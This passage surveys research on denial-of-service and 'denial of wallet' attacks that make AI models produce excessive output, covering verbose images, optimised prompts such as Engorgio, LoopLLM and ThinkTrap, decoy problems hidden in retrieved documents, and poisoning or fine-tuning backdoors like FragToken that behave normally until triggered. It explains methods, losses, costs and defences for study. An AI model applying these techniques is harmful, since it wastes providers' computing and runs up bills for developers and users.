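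Wang and colleagues conclude that their search performs comparably to white-box attacks, but they ran those attacks for only 50 steps. Gao and colleagues had used 1,000 steps and made BLIP's captions 32 times as long, an increase of about 3,100% rather than 125%. The two papers differ in other settings too, including how BLIP chose its tokens, but the gap is far too large to call the methods comparable. On present evidence, an attacker without the model's weights can roughly double the length of a short caption, and an attacker with them can sometimes multiply it by 20 or 30.

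Some of the black-box attack's increase in caption length may be possible without a search. Heavy JPEG compression of ordinary photographs made BLIP's captions 29% longer on MS-COCO, compared with 72% for the attack. On Flamingo, compression made captions slightly shorter, so the attack's 128% increase there comes from the search.

Wang and colleagues also ran open models on their own GPU, with the weights hidden from the attack program, rather than testing a real service. They assumed that the service would return token probabilities as well as text. A service could withhold the probabilities, but a search guided by length alone still made Flamingo's captions 64% longer, half the increase from the full attack.

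### What a deployed service would change

An attacker who can write the prompt hardly needs an altered image. In an example from Gao and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 described a photograph in 10 tokens when asked for one sentence and in 223 when asked for details, a 22-fold increase that required no search for an adversarial input. Text prompts that make language models produce much longer outputs came into use from 2024. Altered images matter more where the service sets the prompt and strangers supply the pictures, as in an app that describes a blind user's surroundings or a site that captions every upload.

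The papers on the captioning attack, verbose images and the gradient-free search did not test resizing as a defence. BLIP takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, and most of the other models take 224 by 224. A service that accepts ordinary photographs has to shrink them first, which blends neighbouring pixels and could weaken an attack that relies on a fine pattern. An attacker who knows the resizing method could include it in the white-box search. In a black-box search on the live service, every trial image would already go through the same resizing. Resizing should therefore be most effective against images that an attacker crafts elsewhere and transfers to the service.

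There is little evidence on whether compressing images or reducing their colours weakens these attacks. Wang and colleagues tested quantization, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image, and found that the increase in Flamingo's caption length fell only from 128% to 124%. They and the captioning researchers used JPEG compression only on ordinary images, as a comparison, and did not test whether the attack images still worked after compression. White-box alterations are smaller than black-box ones, so compression might remove more of them, but that is a guess.

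**Output caps.** Gao and colleagues did test these. They varied the cap on BLIP-2 and measured the result on MS-COCO.

| Output cap | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, attacked | Latency, attacked | Amplification factor, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7.9 | 62 | 2.25 s | 7.8 |
| 256 | 8.2 | 109 | 4.04 s | 13 |
| 512 | 8.8 | 227 | 7.97 s | 26 |
| 1,024 | 8.2 | 418 | 13.92 s | 51 |

The average attacked answer was 41 to 48% of the cap in every case. This is roughly consistent with about two in five answers running to the cap, wherever it was set, and the rest staying short. Halving the cap therefore almost halved the average length of attacked answers and did not affect ordinary ones. The factor of 26 in the main experiment is largely a result of choosing a cap of 512.

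Gao and colleagues nevertheless argue that capping output length is not a workable defence, because some users want one sentence and others want a full page. They note that providers had been raising their caps, to 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8,192 for GPT-4 Turbo. Their argument is sound for a general assistant that must serve every request under one high cap, but much weaker for a service with a fixed prompt. A captioner whose ordinary answers average 9 tokens could use a cap of 64 and rarely cut anything off, and the attack could then add only a few dozen tokens.

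No one tested the attacks against a service's actual charges, but the way a service charges determines who bears the loss. If it bills the sender for each output token, an attacker who makes BLIP-2 write 227 tokens instead of 9 pays about 26 times as much for the output, and the provider is paid for the extra computing time. The attack makes more financial sense against a free service, a flat subscription, or an app that forwards strangers' images to a rented model at the developer's expense. This last case is called denial of wallet, an attack that harms the victim by running up a bill rather than causing an outage.

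The 5,000 queries in the gradient-free search also create work for the service. If the finished image roughly doubles the length of a caption, each use adds about one ordinary caption's worth of output, so the attacker would have to send it thousands of times to cause as much extra work as the search already did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that limits on the number of requests would hinder the search. An attacker who could send 5,000 requests unnoticed might do just as well to send 5,000 ordinary photographs, unless the aim is an image that keeps causing extra work when other people submit it.

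## From 2024: language models driven to their output limit

In 2020, the two main ways to raise a network's energy use or latency were lengthening its output and reducing the number of zero activations. Lengthening the output also works on large language models, since a longer answer takes more time and energy on any hardware. Reducing zeros mostly did not carry over, because language models usually run on GPUs, which gain little from scattered zeros, and many use activation functions that are smoother than ReLU and rarely return exactly zero.

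The misspellings that had slowed down translators also lost much of their effect. In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that those attacks targeted models with a separate encoder and decoder, and that newer models tolerate typing errors better. They ran LLMEffiChecker, the successor to *NMTSloth*, on seven models trained to follow instructions. On five of them, the altered prompts led to shorter answers than normal prompts did.

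### The factor at the output cap

If an attack makes every answer run to the output cap C, and ordinary answers average n tokens, then

amplification factor (tokens) = C ÷ n

Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026), in *BenchOverflow*, measured the length of ordinary answers from nine models under a cap of 5,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet's answers averaged 310 tokens and GPT-5's averaged 1,933, probably because OpenAI counts hidden reasoning as output. An attack that always reached the cap would therefore multiply Claude Sonnet's average output by 16 and GPT-5's by only 2.6, though both models would produce 5,000 tokens.

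### Lowering the probability of EOS

Dong and colleagues' attack, Engorgio, searches for a prompt of 32 tokens that makes EOS unlikely throughout the answer. A white-box attacker minimises

Σ pᵢ(EOS) + λ Σ H(wᵢ₊₁, pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the model's probability distribution for the token after position i, and the sums run over every position up to the maximum length. The search works on the prompt and a rough guess at the answer together. At each position it keeps a set of gradually adjustable weights w over the whole vocabulary. H is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model itself would predict the guessed text. This second term matters because the attacker eventually sends only the first 32 tokens, and the model has to write the rest. On the model LLaMA-7B, adding it raised the share of outputs that reached the cap from 80% to 94%.

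Dong and colleagues tested 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Six were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and seven were trained further (fine-tuned) on instructions and conversations. They report outputs roughly 2 to 13 times as long as normal, but most of this range comes from differences in normal output lengths and output caps. LLaMA-2-7B, a base model, reached the cap of 1,024 tokens on 69% of normal prompts. Engorgio raised this to 100%, but the average output became only 1.25 times as long. With the same cap, the fine-tuned models' outputs became 2.5 to 5.3 times as long. The figure of 13 comes from one model, Samantha, with a cap of 4,096 tokens and an added request for a long answer. With a cap of 1,024, the same attack made Samantha's outputs 4.2 times as long.

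The results for fine-tuned models also depended on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The main results for at least three of these models used a temperature of 0.1, which makes the output almost predictable. At 0.7, the share of outputs that reached the cap fell from 98% to 33% on StableLM and from 90% to 24% on Samantha. Adding a request for a long answer before the Engorgio prompt raised StableLM's share back to 83%.

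Two later groups had much less success with Engorgio. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopLLM*, tried it on 12 chat models, and only 1 to 10% of prompts reached the cap. They suspect that the original tests left out the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Without a template, the success rate rose to 74% on one model and 82% on another. This can't be the whole explanation, since Dong and colleagues describe building each fine-tuned model's template into the search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FragToken*, found that Engorgio prompts produced 19% fewer output tokens than ordinary ones. A 32-token Engorgio prompt can suppress EOS for a thousand tokens or more, but the attack doesn't seem to work reliably outside its original set-up.

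### Repetition loops

In an early test, *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) optimised a 64-token prompt to make Llama 2's chat model start its answer by repeating a greeting 24 times. The model usually carried on, and its answers averaged 6,019 tokens, 47 times the normal 128. The researchers found this objective more effective than alternatives such as suppressing EOS.

Li and colleagues explain that repetition is hard to stop because another repetition becomes more likely once a text has repeated itself several times. They measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one dominates. As the repetitions accumulated, entropy fell towards zero, so the model was unlikely to produce EOS. In chat models, repetition in the user's message alone did not have this effect, because the models treated it as irrelevant,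 but a few repetitions in the answer did.

LoopLLM therefore adds 30 tokens to an ordinary question and adjusts them to minimise

−(1/N) Σ log [pᵢ(t₁) + … + pᵢ(t_c)]

where N is the length of the answer and t₁ to t_c are the tokens of a short segment. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to any token from the segment at every position. One version uses a segment of a single token and the other a phrase of five. The following table shows average output lengths for the single-token version on six of the 12 models. A prompt "succeeded" if more than an eighth of its 16 runs reached the cap, which means at least three.

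| Model and output cap | Ordinary | LLMEffiChecker | Engorgio | LoopLLM | LoopLLM prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, 8,192 | 298 | 1,497 | 461 | 7,439 | 91% |
| Llama3-8B, 4,096 | 353 | 1,486 | 396 | 3,892 | 94% |
| GLM4-9B, 4,096 | 188 | 1,219 | 289 | 3,730 | 90% |
| Vicuna-7B, 2,048 | 233 | 815 | 285 | 1,507 | 68% |
| Llama3-1B, 1,024 | 294 | 680 | 399 | 1,024 | 100% |
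| StableLM-3B, 1,024 | 222 | 619 | 353 | 712 | 46% |

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that LoopLLM reached over 90% of the maximum output length, compared with 20% for the baselines. In their results, these figures are the percentages of prompts that succeeded, and LoopLLM's was at least 90% on seven of the 12 models. The success criterion of three runs in 16 is lenient, but the average output lengths support the claim, since they were between 70 and 100% of the maximum on every model.

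A service can easily defend against the single-token version by ending any answer that repeats one token too often. This check reduced the attack's success rate on Llama3-8B from 93% to 14%. It reduced the five-token version's success rate only slightly, from 79% to 76%.

Wang and colleagues measured a smaller effect when they reran LoopLLM. With output capped at 2,048 tokens, the attack multiplied the number of tokens by 2.84, while always reaching the cap would have multiplied it by 6.3. They had the model always pick the most probable token, a setting that Li and colleagues had found to weaken the attack. *Breaking the Loop* (2025) describes how loops can also be a reliability problem for ordinary users. It reports that they occur across mainstream models and presents a black-box method for producing them.

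### Ordinary requests for long answers

Asking for a very long answer is the simplest attack, but in 2024 it worked poorly. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) wrote 125 plain requests for tasks such as repetition, counting and writing long articles, and tried them on seven models. Some requests asked for as many as 16,000 items or words, yet the answers averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens on every model. The researchers suggest that a model rarely writes an answer longer than the longest one in its fine-tuning data. They tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on repetitive answers of different lengths. Longer training answers led to longer outputs, but only for requests to repeat something.

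Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Crabs*, found a way past this limit without access to the weights. Their attack, AutoDoS, uses GPT-4o to split a broad question into many sub-questions that don't overlap. It then revises the instructions around them until the target model answers every part in detail. The prompt also understates how long the answer should be, to avoid a refusal. They tested 11 models through public programming interfaces (APIs), and all of them reached their output caps: 16,384 tokens for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 8,192 for most of the others and 4,096 for the Gemma models. The outputs were more than 7 times as long as ordinary ones. In the same study, Gao and colleagues' plain requests got at most about 1,300 tokens from GPT-4o.

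AutoDoS is sensitive to wording, however. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the length stated in the prompt, GPT-4o's output dropped from 16,384 tokens to 10.

Their headline figure, a 250-fold increase in latency, comes from a simulation on a server with two consumer GPUs. Latency in that test is one divided by the throughput. For the model Ministral, throughput fell from 1.707 to 0.007 requests per unit of time, so the ratio is calculated from a number with only one significant digit. The total time that users spent on a request rose 18-fold, from 15.4 to 277.2 seconds, and this is a better measure of what they would notice.

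By 2026, simpler attacks seemed to work. Feiglin and colleagues tested nine kinds of plain request, such as demands for thousands of items, requests for text with no stopping point, and role-play. They ran 100 prompts of each kind four times on all nine models, and every model wrote longer answers to these requests than to ordinary chat messages. Answers reached the 5,000-token cap most often when the prompt explicitly demanded great length or set a task whose output breaks into unusually many tokens. The difference from the 2024 results may mean that developers have since trained models to give longer answers, which would raise the limit that Gao and colleagues described. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies used different models and prompts.

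Refusals gave uneven protection. GPT-5 refused 10% of the demands for very long outputs, while the small model Qwen-3-4B refused 82%. Some models wrote thousands of tokens after saying they would not do the task. Feiglin and colleagues also tried adding a fixed reminder to be concise. This shortened the answers to most kinds of request but made ordinary answers worse on most models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ordinary answers shrank from 647 tokens to 51, and the share that fully answered the question fell from 93% to 55%.

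In *NaturalSloth*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also argue that attackers often don't need optimised nonsense. They started with human-written, natural-sounding requests for impractical and pointless tasks, and used several AI agents to produce many more. These requests consistently caused excessive output in both open and proprietary models, and more when combined with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

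In Wang and colleagues' reruns, a fixed instruction to be verbose multiplied output tokens by 2.73 without any search, almost the same as LoopLLM's 2.84. An optimised prompt mainly helps an attacker when the model refuses or cuts short a plain request.

### Do the prompts transfer?

Attack prompts transfer best between closely related models. Dong and colleagues crafted Engorgio prompts on base models and sent them to fine-tuned versions of the same models. They report outputs 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as normal, based on two pairs, LLaMA-7B to Koala (1.4 times) and LLaMA-2-7B to Orca (2.2 times). Prompts could transfer better between two models fine-tuned from the same base. Those crafted on Vicuna reached the output cap 96% of the time on Koala, which also comes from LLaMA.

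Prompts transfer less well between model families. Li and colleagues crafted LoopLLM prompts on Llama3-8B and sent them to six models outside the Llama 3 family. The output cap was 1,024 tokens for the first four models and 2,048 for the two commercial ones. They then crafted prompts on two sizes of Llama 3 at once by summing the gradients, which requires models that split text into tokens in the same way.

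| Target | Ordinary tokens | Crafted on one model | Crafted on two | Prompts that succeeded (two models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 208 | 438 | 624 | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 268 | 567 | 674 | 47% |
| Vicuna-7B | 231 | 428 | 473 | 21% |
| Phi4-mini | 295 | 647 | 843 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 341 | 672 | 927 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 437 | 648 | 894 | 37% |

Here too, it matters whether the models are related. Vicuna is derived from an older Llama model, and prompts crafted on two sizes of Llama 2 doubled the success rate on it, from 21% to 42%. Without using the commercial models' weights, the attack made outputs 2.7 times as long as normal on DeepSeek-V3 and 2.0 times as long on Gemini. These increases are far below the factors of 11 to 25 that LoopLLM achieved on the larger Llama models using their weights.

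Prompts in plain language transfer better between models, probably because different models interpret the same request in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues built AutoDoS prompts against six models and tried each on nine targets. In 43 of the 54 combinations, the output came within 10% of the model's output cap, although five of those 43 tested a prompt on the model it was built for. When a prompt failed, the output could be very short. One prompt built against Llama produced only 10 tokens from GPT-4o mini, although it produced 16,384 from GPT-4o.

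Even plain requests affect models differently. Feiglin and colleagues compared the lengths of different models' answers to the same prompts and found a correlation of about 0.7 between two Llama models but only 0.23 between two generations of Gemma.

Several of these tests used live commercial services. AutoDoS ran on GPT-4o, LoopLLM on DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the BenchOverflow prompts on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers measured the length of the answers or the time taken to produce them, but not the load on the provider's machines or the delay to its other customers. Measurements of load and delay come from servers that the researchers controlled, such as the StableLM service that Dong and colleagues rented from Hugging Face for Engorgio.

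Dong and colleagues argue that an attacker often doesn't need transfer, because many services run models with public weights. Free services also tend to limit requests rather than tokens, so an attacker benefits from making each answer as long as possible. They exclude OpenAI's pay-per-token service from their threat model.

### Planting long answers in the model

Some attacks change the model instead of the prompt, as sponge poisoning does in image networks. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten samples through OpenAI's own service, for less than a dollar. Nine samples were ordinary, and the tenth paired a request to repeat something with an answer of the maximum length. Afterwards, every test request for repetition produced 16,384 tokens, against 489 from a model fine-tuned on ten ordinary samples. The 34-fold increase is again the output cap divided by the normal length. Answers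 to other requests kept the same quality and about the same length, so ordinary testing would probably miss the change.

The attack's success depends on the kind of poisoned sample. Samples with long articles or source code didn't work on GPT-4o mini. In Zhang and colleagues' white-box rerun, the repetition version made Ministral-8B produce only 142 tokens, while a counting version reached the model's output limit.

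An attacker who publishes a model has more control. Training answers normally end with an end-of-sequence token (EOS), which teaches the model when to stop. Gao and colleagues remove EOS from the poisoned answers and add a trigger to the matching prompts, so the model learns not to end its answer when the trigger is present. They also describe a training loss that directly lowers the probability of EOS. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. When Wang and colleagues tested triggered prompts on a model with 1% poisoned training data, the repetitive version of the attack multiplied output tokens by 6.29, which is almost exactly their output cap divided by the normal length. The version that apparently uses this loss increased output tokens by only 2%.

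BitHydra, the bit-flip attack mentioned earlier, achieves the same goal without training. According to Feiglin and colleagues' summary, it flips a few bits in the weights to suppress EOS, and outputs then run close to the maximum length. A few bits can have such a large effect because the model uses the same stored weights to compute the probability of EOS at every step.

### More tokens for the same text

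FragToken, which Wang and colleagues described in September 2026, makes a model generate more tokens without making its answer longer. A tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens, always encodes a given word in one standard way, but a model can also write the word as several shorter tokens that spell the same letters. If "running" is normally one token, the model might write "run", "n" and "ing", which looks the same to the reader but takes three steps instead of one.

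Models rarely do this on their own, so the attacker has to train them to. Wang and colleagues imagine a contractor who fine-tunes a model for a company and returns it with this habit. Their measure is the token inflation ratio:

tokens that the model wrote ÷ tokens in the standard encoding of the same text

The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B to split everything into the smallest possible pieces. The ratio rose to 4.11, but average accuracy on three sets of test questions fell from 81.9% to 72.4%. FragToken, which is more moderate, trains the model on its own answers, so that only the splitting is new, and undoes about half of the possible splits by following the tokenizer's own rules for joining pieces.

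On four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average ratio was between 1.99 and 2.46. Compared with models fine-tuned on the same answers in standard tokens, average accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points on three models and rose by 6.8 points on the fourth. The loss was larger in mathematics, where Llama's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 78.5%.

In a test of serving costs, the model altered by FragToken wrote 2.56 times as many tokens and took 2.44 times as long, while the visible text became 10% shorter. This increase is small compared with attacks that reach the output cap, but it applies to every request, whoever sends it. By contrast, if 10% of requests are malicious, an attack that multiplies their tokens by 2.84 raises the total by 17%. A provider that charges by the token would bill its customers for FragToken's extra tokens.

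Wang and colleagues report that five detection methods flagged FragToken's outputs no more often than normal ones. These methods look for strange prompts or for repetition, and FragToken produces neither. None of them compares the number of tokens in an output with the number in the standard encoding of the same text. A company could run that check with its existing tokenizer, and the ratio of the two counts should be very close to 1 for an ordinary model.

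## From 2025: reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Each of these reasoning tokens takes as much computation to generate as a token of the answer, and the model generates more of them for problems that appear harder. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the number of tokens varies without an attack. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 791 tokens on average for short factual questions and 18,136 for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning phase, wrote 195 and 3,738. The ratios are similar, at 23 and 19, but DeepSeek-R1 averaged over 14,000 more tokens than DeepSeek-V3 on the AIME problems.

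Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, point out that OpenAI and Anthropic hide the reasoning tokens from users, partly to stop other developers from training models on them. Two identical answers can differ greatly in cost, and someone who sees only the answers won't notice.

Reasoning models can spend longer on a puzzle than on problems that people find harder. On average, three models wrote 21,080 reasoning tokens for a Sudoku puzzle, but only 8,923 for a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 1,464 for one in quantum physics. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model reasons longest when a problem has many small steps that it can check, because it goes back and tries again whenever a check fails. It would be less likely to continue if it couldn't check its steps.

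### Who attacks and who pays

In some attacks, the attacker is a user of the service. A subscriber who pays a flat fee sends a prompt that makes the model reason for a long time, and the provider bears the cost.

In other attacks, the attacker is a third party who writes a web page, document or tool that someone else's application reads. The user asks an ordinary question and gets an ordinary answer, but the developer or the user pays for reasoning that neither wanted. Charging by the token deters attackers who pay for their own queries, but here it lets the attacker run up someone else's bill, which is called denial of wallet.

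### Decoy problems in outside text

OverThink is a third-party attack in which the attacker hides a decoy problem in text that an application will pass to its model. The model solves the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question. If the model has no plausible reason to solve the decoy, it tends to ignore the problem, or it may solve it and mention the solution in its answer. The attacker therefore adds a pretext under which the solution affects only a trivial detail of the answer.

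Kumar and colleagues tested a general-purpose decoy on nine models. Reasoning length increased most for OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages. It rose 46-fold, from 160 tokens to 7,440, and o1 answered every question correctly with and without the decoy. Total output, including the visible answer, rose 39-fold.

The factor of 46 is largely due to the low baseline. On all five sets of questions, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens under attack. Without the attack, it used 160 to 1,300, so the amplification factor ranged from 46 down to 6. The decoy seems to add a roughly fixed amount of reasoning, about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens on this model, whatever the user asks. DeepSeek-R1 was less consistent, reasoning 20 times as long on SQuAD but at most about twice as long on MuSR, a set of puzzles about long stories. Accuracy on MuSR rose in some tests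 and fell in others, by up to 14 percentage points, with about 50 questions in each test.

An attacker can search for stronger decoys with a program that shows a language model a few decoys and how much reasoning each one caused, asks for new variants, tests them on a dummy question and repeats. On GPT-5, this raised the amplification factor in reasoning tokens from 6.4 to 21.2 for a decoy that fits any document. A decoy written to match the subject of one document reached 27.7. On DeepSeek-R1, the two optimised decoys reached 11.4 and 23.3, but accuracy fell from 90% to about 80%, and the document-specific decoy left traces in some answers. The strongest versions of the attack are therefore easier to notice than the version behind the 46-fold result.

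Decoys transfer fairly well between models, probably because they are real problems in plain language. Decoys optimised on o1 made DeepSeek-R1 reason 12 times as long, slightly more than those optimised on R1 itself. Decoys from the smaller o1-mini were weaker and made o1 reason only 2.9 times as long. Newer models aren't more resistant. Under attack, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens, while Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, used 3,900.

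Decoys in pictures had a smaller effect. Kumar and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as an unusual art style or facts in another language, to 15 images, and three models produced 1.5 to 2.7 times as much reasoning.

In the tests on text, the researchers put the decoy directly into the document that the model received. A real attacker must also get the application to choose that document. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program picks passages from a large collection and adds them to the prompt. *CODE* (2026) describes an attack that includes getting the passages chosen. The attacker poisons the collection with contradictory material meant to prolong the model's deliberation, and needs no access to the model or to the user's prompt. The attack works only when a user's question leads the search program to the poisoned passages, so the total extra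 computation depends on how often people ask about that subject.

### A model that writes puzzles

ReasoningBomb is an attack by a user on a provider. Liu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write short puzzles that make other models reason for a long time. Training it by sending each puzzle to a target model and rewarding long responses would become slower as the puzzles improved. Across seven puzzles of increasing strength, the time per test rose from 23 to 191 seconds.

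They avoided this by predicting the length instead. An open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model reads the puzzle, and a small network estimates from its activations how long the reasoning would be, before the model has written anything. The reward for a puzzle p is

R(p) = r_len(p) + w · r_div(p)

where r_len is the predicted length on a rescaled logarithmic scale and r_div measures how much the puzzle differs from others in the same batch. The constant w sets the weight of this second term. Without it, the writer produced almost the same puzzle every time, which would help a service to recognise the attack or reuse earlier work. The predictor is rough. Given two puzzles that it had not seen in training, it picked the one that led to longer reasoning 71% of the time, but this was enough to guide the training.

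The group tested the puzzles on two ordinary language models, five open reasoning models and three commercial ones. The table gives averages over all ten.

| Prompts | Input tokens | Output tokens | Output ÷ input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 32 | 1,158 | 36 |
| Everyday reasoning questions (SimpleBench) | 170 | 4,267 | 25 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 123 | 11,926 | 97 |
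| Puzzles from the model before training | 270 | 13,904 | 51 |
| ReasoningBomb, at most 128 tokens | 59 | 17,096 | 287 |
| ReasoningBomb, at most 256 tokens | 180 | 18,759 | 104 |
| ReasoningBomb, at most 512 tokens | 375 | 17,570 | 47 |

Liu and colleagues report that their puzzles draw 6 to 7 times as many tokens as benign queries, which matches a comparison with the average of the first two rows. The version that produced 18,759 tokens drew 16 times as many as short factual questions, 4.4 times as many as everyday reasoning questions and 1.6 times as many as competition mathematics. An attacker can get most of this effect without training, by asking a model for hard puzzles. Before any training, the same small model wrote puzzles that drew 13,904 tokens, and training raised this by 35%.

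The ratio of 286.7 in the paper's abstract is not an amplification factor, because it includes no comparison with ordinary use. Short factual questions have a ratio of 36 (last column). The ratio can also rise while the damage falls. The 128-token version makes the models write fewer tokens than the 256-token version, but its ratio is nearly three times as high. A high ratio would matter to an attacker who pays for input or has little room for it. But Liu and colleagues assume a flat-fee service that limits the number of messages, where a 180-token prompt costs the attacker no more than a 59-token one.

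On the commercial models, the 256-token version of ReasoningBomb drew 24,701 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 21,646 from Gemini 3 Pro and 6,783 from GPT-5. Short factual questions had drawn 401, 781 and 1,232, in the same order. The researchers used only 15 puzzles per version on these services, to limit the load. The older AutoDoS prompts, which are far longer, drew more tokens than ReasoningBomb from Claude (32,285) and GPT-5 (8,460), though mostly in the answer and not in the reasoning.

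Kumar and colleagues, who developed OverThink, and Liu and colleagues, who developed ReasoningBomb, each tested the other's attack and found it weak. Kumar and colleagues found that ReasoningBomb raised o1's reasoning by only about 10 to 20%. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 1,067 tokens when given OverThink's decoys, while Kumar and colleagues had found between 3,190 and 4,450 reasoning tokens on questions about Wikipedia articles. Both comparisons probably used the attack outside its intended setting. A ReasoningBomb puzzle is meant to be the whole prompt, but Kumar and colleagues apparently used it alongside a user's question. OverThink's decoys are meant for documents that an application retrieves, but Liu and colleagues sent them as direct prompts.

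### Searching with nothing but the answer's length

In *ThinkTrap*, a paper for the February 2026 NDSS security conference, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can only send text and count the tokens that come back. Searching directly over tokens is inefficient because changing one token can alter the answer abruptly. The numbers that represent each token inside a model can be changed gradually, but there are too many to search efficiently. With 4,096 numbers per token, a 20-token prompt has 81,920.

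ThinkTrap searches over just 20 numbers, z. A fixed random matrix A expands them into a full set of token representations,

E = Az

and the program replaces each token's part of E with the nearest real token in an open model's vocabulary. It sends the resulting text to the target and records the length of the output. Each round tries several versions of z, keeps those that led to the longest outputs and samples new ones around them.

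The researchers capped outputs at 4,096 tokens and tested eight models. On four, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the search reached the cap after using a total of 10,000 output tokens. The others took up to 100,000. At mid-2025 prices, a search cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek-R1, 10 cents on Gemini and 44 cents on OpenAI's model.

The search needed few tokens partly because of the models it was tested on. A budget of 10,000 tokens covers only two outputs at the 4,096-token cap, or about a dozen of 800 tokens, so the search had little to learn from before it succeeded. Long outputs must have been easy to find on those four models. The cap is also low for a reasoning model, since DeepSeek-R1 produced 18,136 tokens on competition problems in Liu and colleagues' tests. ThinkTrap's results are better evidence that an attacker can find long outputs using few tokens than of how long those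 outputs can get.

Li and colleagues crafted the prompts on a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning examples from R1. The outputs often passed 4,096 tokens on models from a different family that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the same examples, but stayed below 800 on other Llama models. The researchers conclude that the weakness probably comes from the fine-tuning data, not the underlying model. On unrelated models, most outputs were also below 800 tokens, so an attacker would usually have to repeat the search for each target.

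### Induced self-doubt

In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier attacks for trying to control too much of the output. If an attack aims for a long repetition, or a low probability of EOS at every step, one unexpected token can lead the model away from the planned text. Their attack tries to make the model begin its output with a short phrase of doubt, after which it is supposed to keep questioning itself.

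A white-box attacker searches for 20 tokens to place before an ordinary question, and minimises

L = L_doubt + 10 · L_attention + L_entropy

L_doubt is low when the model is likely to start with the chosen phrase. Optimizing for this alone often failed, because the phrase had lost its influence thousands of tokens later. The researchers traced the failures to attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. In those cases, the model gave the opening phrase little weight at the points where it reconsidered its reasoning. L_attention is low when that weight is high. L_entropy is low when the model spreads probability across many possible next tokens, which counters the usual rise in confidence as it approaches an answer.

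The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 100 questions per model.

| Model | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, white-box attack | Factor, white-box | Factor, black-box | Accuracy, ordinary to white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 | 18.5 | 99.4% to 70.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 97.8% to 71.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 99.5% to 76.3% |

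The factor of 31.5 comes from the smallest model and the easiest questions. That model's latency rose less, by a factor of 22, from 4.7 to 105.4 seconds. On MATH-500, a harder set on which the models ordinarily write more, the white-box factors were 7.5, 4.9 and 1.8 in the same order. On QwQ-32B, an older white-box attack that targets reasoning had already reached 2,748 tokens on GSM8K, so Chatter Attack added only 20%.

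Users would probably notice this attack, because it cut the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.5% to 16.4%. Miao and colleagues explain that many outputs reached the generation limit before the final answer. The loss of accuracy matters little if the attacker is also the user and doesn't need the answer, but it makes the attack less suitable for a poisoned document, where a wrong or missing answer could lead someone to investigate.

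The black-box version uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the losses of earlier prompts and picks the next prompt where the predicted loss is low or very uncertain. It doesn't need gradients, but the attacker must get token probabilities from the service because the loss includes the probability of the chosen phrase. ThinkTrap works without token probabilities.

### Tests on small servers

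All three groups with prompt attacks also tested them on their own servers. Li and colleagues report in their abstract that ThinkTrap can reduce a service's throughput to 1% of normal, but this result comes from their private servers. They sent only a limited number of queries to commercial services. One of the private servers ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards from 2018, with outputs of up to 32,768 tokens. At ten attack prompts a minute, it ran out of memory after about 80 prompts. Li and colleagues estimate that each prompt caused about four minutes of computation, so a server this small would have fallen behind with any requests that long.

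Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handles one request at a time on eight A100 GPUs. When 10% of requests were ReasoningBomb puzzles and the output cap was about 32,000 tokens, the puzzles took up 64.3% of the computing time, and the server completed half as many ordinary requests per minute. The 64.3% share follows almost directly from how long each request takes. If an attack request takes 16 times as long as an ordinary one, one attack for every nine ordinary requests takes 16 of every 25 units of time, or 64%. With a cap of about 4,000 tokens, the puzzles' share was 27.4%. Real services process many requests together, so the simulation can't show how long each user would wait.

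Miao and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter model with vLLM, a widely used serving program that combines requests. At 20 requests a minute, replacing 10% of ordinary requests with attacks made the time to first token two to three times as long.

### Agents that do extra work

An agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, then reads the results and decides what to do next. The output cap applies to each step, not to the whole task. If the cap is M tokens and the agent takes n steps, it can write up to nM tokens. An attacker can try to increase both the number of steps and the length of each one.

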